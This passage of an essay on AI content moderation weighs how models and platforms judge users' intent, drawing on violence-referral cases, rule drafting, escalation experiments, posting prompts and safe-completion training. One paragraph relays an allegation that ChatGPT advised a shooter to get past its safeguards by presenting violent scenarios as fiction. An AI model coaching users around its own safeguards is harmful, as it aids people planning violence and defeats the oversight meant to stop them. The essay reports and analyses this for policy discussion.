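A large staff does not guarantee good oversight. Huang cites estimates that ordinary moderators spend 10 to 30 seconds on each post, which is hardly enough time to read a thread. Huang also cites a 2023 finding by OpenAI that a language model labelled content about as accurately as lightly trained moderators, and that well-trained experts were more accurate than both. Current models are far stronger, but the finding suggests that a platform could improve its oversight with a smaller staff if it spent enough of the savings on experts with time to investigate.

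### When a company suspects violence

AI companies already judge the intentions of people who talk to their chatbots. These conversations are private, unlike posts, but the problem is similar, and the consequences of a mistake are much worse than a wrongly removed comment.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the shooting but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the attack. If the province is right, the system detected the danger and the company failed to respond properly,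 so the case is better evidence about human oversight than about a model's ability to judge intent.

The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays an allegation in a Mother Jones article that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article doesn't describe its sources. If the account is accurate, this was an easy way to disguise intent, because novelists make similar requests for innocent reasons.

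After such a case, a company has strong reasons to report more people. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in that quarter but gave no baseline for judging the number. It could reflect careful selection, many needless police visits, or many missed threats.

False alarms are an even bigger problem in detecting planned attacks than in detecting trolling, because planned attacks are much rarer. If 100 of 100 million users are planning violence, and software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless users, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Finding the real threats would then depend almost entirely on the people who review the roughly 10,000 flags.

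Human review seems to have worked in a Florida case described in Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* ("The first person AI reported to the police and got arrested", 2026). A former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, its staff reviewed them, and the company reported him to the FBI. Detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her, which gave them evidence of his intent from outside the chat. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

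*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a woman in a second Florida case faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The outcome of this case is less clear, since a charge is not a conviction. People also describe violent thoughts because those thoughts frighten them.

OpenAI has decided not to rely on intent for some users. Rijo reports that teenagers will no longer get practical details about weapons from ChatGPT, even if they show no sign of violent intent. This rule is based on content, so it will turn away some teenagers who are writing stories or doing homework.

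### Speech that people hold back

People who expect software to judge their motives may decide not to post. This is a particular danger with rules about intent, because even a careful person can't be sure of complying with them, whereas anyone can obey a ban on phone numbers by leaving them out. The woman on the waiting list already has an innocent motive, so she can change only how she sounds. She may soften her question so much that nobody answers it, or decide not to ask.

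The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must create conditions in which people can take part in public debate "without fear", a standard that Vargas Penagos applies to moderation by language models. In *Counterman*, Justice Kagan had a similar worry that people would hold back harmless speech. Both arguments are based on what people are likely to do, without measurements of how many have held back. Measuring that would be difficult, since a platform has no record of posts that people decided not to write. It could look for a drop in questions on sensitive subjects after announcing a new system, but other events might explain the drop.

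OpenAI reports threats against other people but not talk of self-harm. In connection with the Florida arrest, Huxiu raises the problem that users who don't trust this distinction may hide both. Someone afraid of their own violent thoughts could then miss a chance of help, and the company would miss a warning. Therapists face the same conflict between confidentiality and protecting possible victims.

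Leaving abuse alone also silences people. Vargas Penagos notes that some speech is so aggressive towards a group that its members stop speaking. If trolls flood a forum whenever housing comes up, someone who wants to discuss it may stay away even though no moderator has ever misjudged them. Whether abuse or moderators' misjudgments drive more people out could depend on how many trolls the forum has.

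### Human moderators and legitimacy

Human moderators also have biases and contradict one another, so the risks of delegating to AI look different when both are held to the same standard. Huang quotes a description of outsourced reviewers as "poorly paid, inadequately trained, and traumatized" by what they see. Replacing them with AI spares people this harm. Developers can also test a model on the same 10,000 posts before and after every update, and correct any fault they find for every user at once. Retraining thousands of reviewers takes far longer, and some will keep applying the old rule.

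But a developer has to notice a fault before correcting it, and a single correction can also introduce a new fault everywhere the model is used. When Wang and Song tried to fix one model with a better definition, most of its gap for women remained, and the change made it miss hateful sentences about immigrants. Models can also be inconsistent. Huang describes "predictive multiplicity", in which models with similar overall accuracy produce opposite decisions on individual posts, sometimes because of an arbitrary technical choice, such as the random number used to start their training.

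Huang argues that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy. Private platforms restrict people's speech without having been elected, so they need legitimacy, meaning that users have good reason to accept their power. In easy cases, such as obvious spam, a platform earns legitimacy by deciding correctly, quickly and openly. In hard cases, reasonable people disagree about the answer. By Huang's count, 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years had dissents. Huang argues that legitimacy in such cases depends on the platform justifying its decision and letting the people affected take part.

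Huang therefore wants experts to decide hard cases, with language models separating those cases from easy ones, gathering context, drafting explanations and helping users have their say. Huang also objected that language models were slow and expensive, but the cost objection has weakened now that some can label 50,000 posts for about a dollar.

The argument works well for disputes about values, such as whether a platform should allow nudity in news photographs, but less well for motive, because a verdict about why someone posted is either true or false, even if nobody can prove which. A platform that hears the woman out and gives her careful reasons before calling her a troll follows a better procedure than one that deletes her post without explanation, but it still accuses her falsely. Accuracy therefore still matters in hard cases about intent.

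Huang's idea of sorting cases also depends on detecting when a model can't judge a case reliably. Huang suggests sending a case to people when the model's reported confidence is low, or when a model and a human moderator disagree. The first method would miss any post that the model misreads with high confidence, as Lai and colleagues' models sometimes did. The second requires a person to judge the post as well, which loses much of the saving from automation unless the platform checks only a sample of posts or those under appeal.

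## Ways to depend less on a guess about motive

Operators who can't predict which posts a model will misread can still reduce how many decisions depend on motive. They can ban conduct instead of purposes, send doubtful cases to human reviewers, intervene before someone posts, or judge a post by its likely effect, though each option has a tradeoff.

### Rules about conduct

People who write rules for language-model moderators tend to leave intent out. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to apply whatever written rule it receives. Its developers deliberately gave it no rules that required inferring an author's intentions or checking whether a claim was true. They also wanted rules clear enough that people applying them separately would reach nearly the same answers, with an F1 score of at least 0.9. Most rules about bad faith would probably fail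 that test. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) gives "this feels creepy" as an example of a standard that a machine may be unable to interpret. Willner and Chakrabarti founded a company that develops these tools, so they have little reason to exaggerate the tools' limits.

Even rules that look like content rules can be too vague. In a talk reproduced in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), Willner recalls outsourcing Facebook's nudity moderation to India. The rules listed specific violations and then banned anything else "sexually explicit", and the new moderators began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

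Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, advise rule writers to define their terms, split broad bans into narrow categories, and list what a rule doesn't cover before what it does. Following that advice, the town forum could replace "Do not post in bad faith" with something like this:

This rule does not cover:

- a single question or comment, however hostile, sarcastic or unpopular
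- repeated disagreement, if each reply responds to something the other person wrote

A user breaks this rule by:

- posting off topic again in a thread after a moderator has asked them to stop
- asking a question for the third time without responding to the answers
- replying to someone who has asked them to stop
- posting nearly identical text from five or more accounts within an hour, alone or with others

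A moderator can check all of this against the thread and account records, but some sincere people will break any given clause and some trolls will not.

| Clause | A troll who escapes | A sincere user it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic posts | One who provokes people without leaving the subject | A tenant who thinks rents are relevant to a thread about immigration |
| Repeated questions | One who asks a slightly different question each time | The woman on the waiting list, if she ignores answers that she knows are wrong |
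| Replies after a request to stop | One who moves on to a new target | The housing officer, if she corrects a resident who has told her to go away |
| Many accounts | A group that has a chatbot reword each copy | Five neighbours who paste the same complaint about damp |

The rule doesn't cover the man who posts the housing question for sport if he posts it once and then only watches the argument. It also doesn't cover a company employee who poses as a satisfied customer from one account. A troll can also abuse the rule by insulting the housing officer, telling her to stop replying, and reporting her when she defends herself. The forum could add an exception for people correcting false statements about themselves, but then moderators would have to decide what is false.

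In return, the forum no longer has to accuse anyone of lying. If it penalises the woman for ignoring answers, she can point to a reply where she addressed one, and a reviewer can check it. She doesn't have to prove her motive, though she may still find the rule unfair.

An operator can test a rule's wording before using it. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a rule, had a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning, and had another system apply both versions to the same posts. They then read only the posts that received different labels and rewrote whatever had caused the difference. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. The method should expose a phrase like "off topic" if its meaning shifts when the rule is reworded. It is less likely to expose a problem with "bad faith", because a model that relies on a fixed stereotype of how trolls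 write could apply it consistently under both wordings.

Clear rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results for models built to apply written policies. The larger of the two open models scored 46.3% and OpenAI's internal model scored 52.2% on a measure that combines several policies, which makes it harsher than accuracy on one rule.

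Some categories also stay difficult after careful drafting. The CoPE model had an F1 score of 0.91 on hate speech but 0.73 on harassment, where GPT-4o caught 17% of violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the harassment data was inconsistent or the task is inherently hard. An example from Willner's talk suggests why the task might be hard. If one person calls another an elephant, it could be an insult about their weight, a compliment on their wisdom or a remark about their politics, and only someone who knows the two people can tell.

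### Sending disputed posts to people

If a rule does require a judgment about purpose, a model can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people, but it is hard to tell which cases are clear. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, a November 2026 conference paper, Wawer and Chudziak looked for doubtful cases by examining how several AI moderators disagreed.

They ran five copies of a small model, GPT-5.4-Nano, each with a prompt that stressed a different concern: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy voted to keep or remove a post and explained its vote. If at least four of the five votes matched, the copies counted as agreeing.

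Wawer and Chudziak compared the explanations using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the similarity of each of the ten possible pairs and averaged the results. They counted an average of at least 0.72 as similar reasoning, a cut-off they had chosen using a separate set of 200 posts.

The test used 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. It measured human disagreement about each post on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how widely the annotators' ratings were spread.

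| Votes of the five copies | Their reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about posts on which the copies gave similar reasons but voted differently. One such post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. All the copies identified the degrading language and the political context. The copies focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it.

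Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the copies' votes and reasons both match. But people disagreed more about those posts than about posts where the copies' votes matched and their reasons differed. There were only 41 of them, so the finding is tentative, but it is a reason to test the advice before following it.

The main test was whether the method could find the quarter of posts that people disagreed about most. These are the F1 scores:

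| Signal | F1 |
|---|---|
| Votes and reasons combined | 0.59 |
| Model trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement | 0.56 |
| Differences between reasons only | 0.51 |
| Split votes only | 0.50 |
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.47 |

If exactly a quarter of the test posts were in the target group, sending every post to a person would score 0.40, and the simpler signals did little better than that. The combined signal was clearly better but still made many mistakes. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 41% of the most disputed posts. Stated confidence scored low, which counts against Huang's suggestion to send cases to people when the model's output expresses uncertainty.

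An operator also can't simply send human reviewers every post on which the copies disagree. That would have meant reviewing 762 of the 1,000 posts, with an F1 score of at most 0.49. The sample was stratified, so ordinary posts might produce far fewer disagreements, but the method would still need five model answers for each post.

When all five copies had the same prompt instead of different ones, the F1 score fell to 0.50 and the method lost its advantage over comparing reasons alone. It worked about as well with Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.57) and MiniMax M3 (0.58), so it doesn't seem to depend on one model.

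However, disagreement about hate speech is different from uncertainty about intent. Five copies that each gave the housing question a 14% chance of coming from a troll would all vote to keep it, like annotators who all answer "sincere", and the method would treat it as an easy case. Conversely, if a poster says outright that he wants to annoy people, the copies may still disagree about whether the forum should tolerate it. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't determine why people disagree, and that the annotators may have lacked context or made mistakes.

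Researchers could test whether a method that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers detects doubt about motive by running it on posts with an assigned intent. They would check whether the model's errors were concentrated among the posts it sent to reviewers. The reviewers would still need the thread or the account's history as well as the post.

### Prompts before posting

A platform can also act before there is a post to judge. In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to send a reply that its software rated as offensive. The prompt asked whether they wanted to review the reply, and let them send, edit or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports on the six-week experiment, which randomly assigned 219,052 users either to see these prompts or not. Twitter funded the study and employed all three researchers at the time.

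Users who got the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, with no significant change in how many replies they sent overall. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revisions, only 37 made the reply less offensive, 23 made no real change, 18 disguised a swear word (for example with asterisks), and three made the reply more offensive.

The prompts also seem to have had some lasting effect. The group that saw them had 12.9% fewer users who wrote at least five offensive replies during the experiment.

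How people responded to a prompt was poor evidence of intent. People who went on to trigger at least four more prompts cancelled their reply at the first one 11% of the time, the same rate as people who never triggered another. If habitual offenders are more likely to mean harm, knowing that someone cancelled a reply is almost no help in identifying them. Sending the reply unchanged doesn't prove trolling either, since an angry person may stand by every word. The prompts were meant for people who post in the heat of the moment. A troll who has planned a polite-looking question, such as "Why do immigrants get housing before we do?", would never see one, because the wording isn't offensive enough to trigger it.

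Wang and colleagues suggest in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* that platforms ask some users why they are posting or sharing something, and they call the answers "potentially reliable" evidence of intent. But a troll can give the innocent answer. If 90% of sincere posters and 80% of trolls chose "I want to know the answer", that choice would lower the chance that the housing question came from a troll only from 14% to about 13%.

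Asking posters about their purpose is more promising when they want to be understood. Someone about to post a slur who sees the question "Are you quoting this to criticise it?" could add a sentence that makes the criticism clear. The post would then have a better chance of meeting a rule like Meta's, under which posts can be removed if their purpose is unclear. A stated purpose can also make later conduct easier to interpret. If a poster says he wants an answer to his question and then ignores every answer he gets, a moderator has more evidence than the question alone.

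Asking posters afterwards why they wrote something has been less successful at changing behaviour. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot after moderators had removed their toxic comments. About 12% (893 people) agreed, and the researchers assigned some of them to a control group without a chatbot. In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?"

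Many people justified themselves. One said they were toxic only to people who were toxic first, and others complained that the chatbot lacked the context to understand the comment. A few were frank, including one who said they enjoyed venting "vitriol" from behind a keyboard without consequences. In the second wave, the chatbot asked more general questions about behaviour online. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%.

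Yet over the following month, the people who had talked to a chatbot did not behave significantly better than the control group. Their regret may have been sincere, since people often fail to change habits they dislike. But these results offer moderators little support for treating expressed regret as a sign that someone will behave better. The change between the waves also shows how much the answers depended on the question. A platform that asks people to account for one comment should expect more excuses than one that asks how they behave in general.

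Prompts suit rules about visible features of a post better. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a Reddit tool that checks a draft against rules written by a forum's moderators. For example, it can block a title that doesn't end in a question mark and tell the user why. The experiment covered 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 forums.

People with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Automatic removals fell by 34.9%. Moderators removed about as many posts by hand as before, so each submitted post was roughly 18% more likely to be removed by a moderator. Some users may have changed their posts just enough to pass the automatic check while still breaking the rule in a way only a person would notice. A rule about intent would make this problem worse, because the warnings would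 show trolls which phrases to drop.

### Judging the likely effect

OpenAI has moved away from judging intent in how it trains its chatbots. It used to train them either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending largely on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this could fail. OpenAI researchers gave an older model, o3, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister.

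Their alternative, "safe completions", trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. During training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product:

r = h × s

A fully detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, and might get a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation, whether a student or an arsonist is asking.

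Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking in the new way and compared it with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with both innocent and harmful uses and by 10 points on malicious ones. On a smaller set of prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In a separate test, people rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 85% of o3's safe. They found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%.

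GPT-5 Thinking was also a more capable model, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the new training. A fairer comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer on requests with both kinds of use, and about equally safe on malicious ones. People again preferred its help, by 53% to 30%, while the two versions' safety ratings were close (90% against 87%).

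Intent still matters in OpenAI's policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model is supposed to refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Other developers have kept more of the old approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the line between requests a model answers and those it refuses, and aims to make the refusals more constructive.

The parallel with moderation is limited. A chatbot can leave the dangerous part out of its answer, but a moderator receives a finished post. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, while the harm of a provocative question comes mostly from how other people react. If a forum removed posts that were likely to start an argument, its angriest members could silence the woman on the waiting list by starting one whenever she asked a question.

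The parallel works better if the moderator has more options than keeping or removing a post. When someone asks the housing question, the forum could leave it up, pin the council's allocation rules beneath it and limit how often each person can reply. This would answer the woman's question and give the man less of the argument he wanted. The forum has to predict how the thread will go, but it can check that prediction later, which it can't do with a guess about motive. None of the safe-completion experiments tested anything like this on a forum.

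### Lighter penalties when intent is uncertain

A moderator who is unsure about someone's intent can also choose a response that does less damage if the guess is wrong. The probability needed to justify a response depends on its costs and benefits:

minimum probability of trolling = harm to a sincere poster ÷ (harm to a sincere poster + benefit if the poster is a troll)

Suppose that banning a sincere person does 19 times as much harm as banning a troll does good. The moderator should then be at least 95% sure that a poster is a troll before banning them. If removing a sincere person's post without a strike does as much harm as removing a troll's post does good, 50% is enough. If a polite reminder of the rules does a tenth as much harm when the poster is sincere as it does good when the poster is a troll, about 9% is enough. By these invented figures, the housing question, with a 14% chance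 of being trolling, would justify only the reminder.

The evidence for lighter penalties is mostly indirect. Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, who found that Reddit users were less likely to have later posts removed if they had received an explanation for an earlier removal. They also cite another 2019 study, by Tyler and others, that found a similar result for users who were taught a platform's rules. Foote and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which more than two-thirds of the accounts that posted extremely toxic comments did so only occasionally and mostly took part in good faith. A permanent ban for one such comment would therefore remove many people who usually behave well.

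None of this research varied the penalty according to how sure a moderator was about intent. A forum could test this by randomly giving users whose intent was in doubt either a reminder or a short suspension, then comparing later violations and how many people left. It should also count how many people received each response, because moderators may use reminders far more freely than suspensions. At a threshold of 9%, as many as ten sincere people could get a reminder for every troll who gets one.
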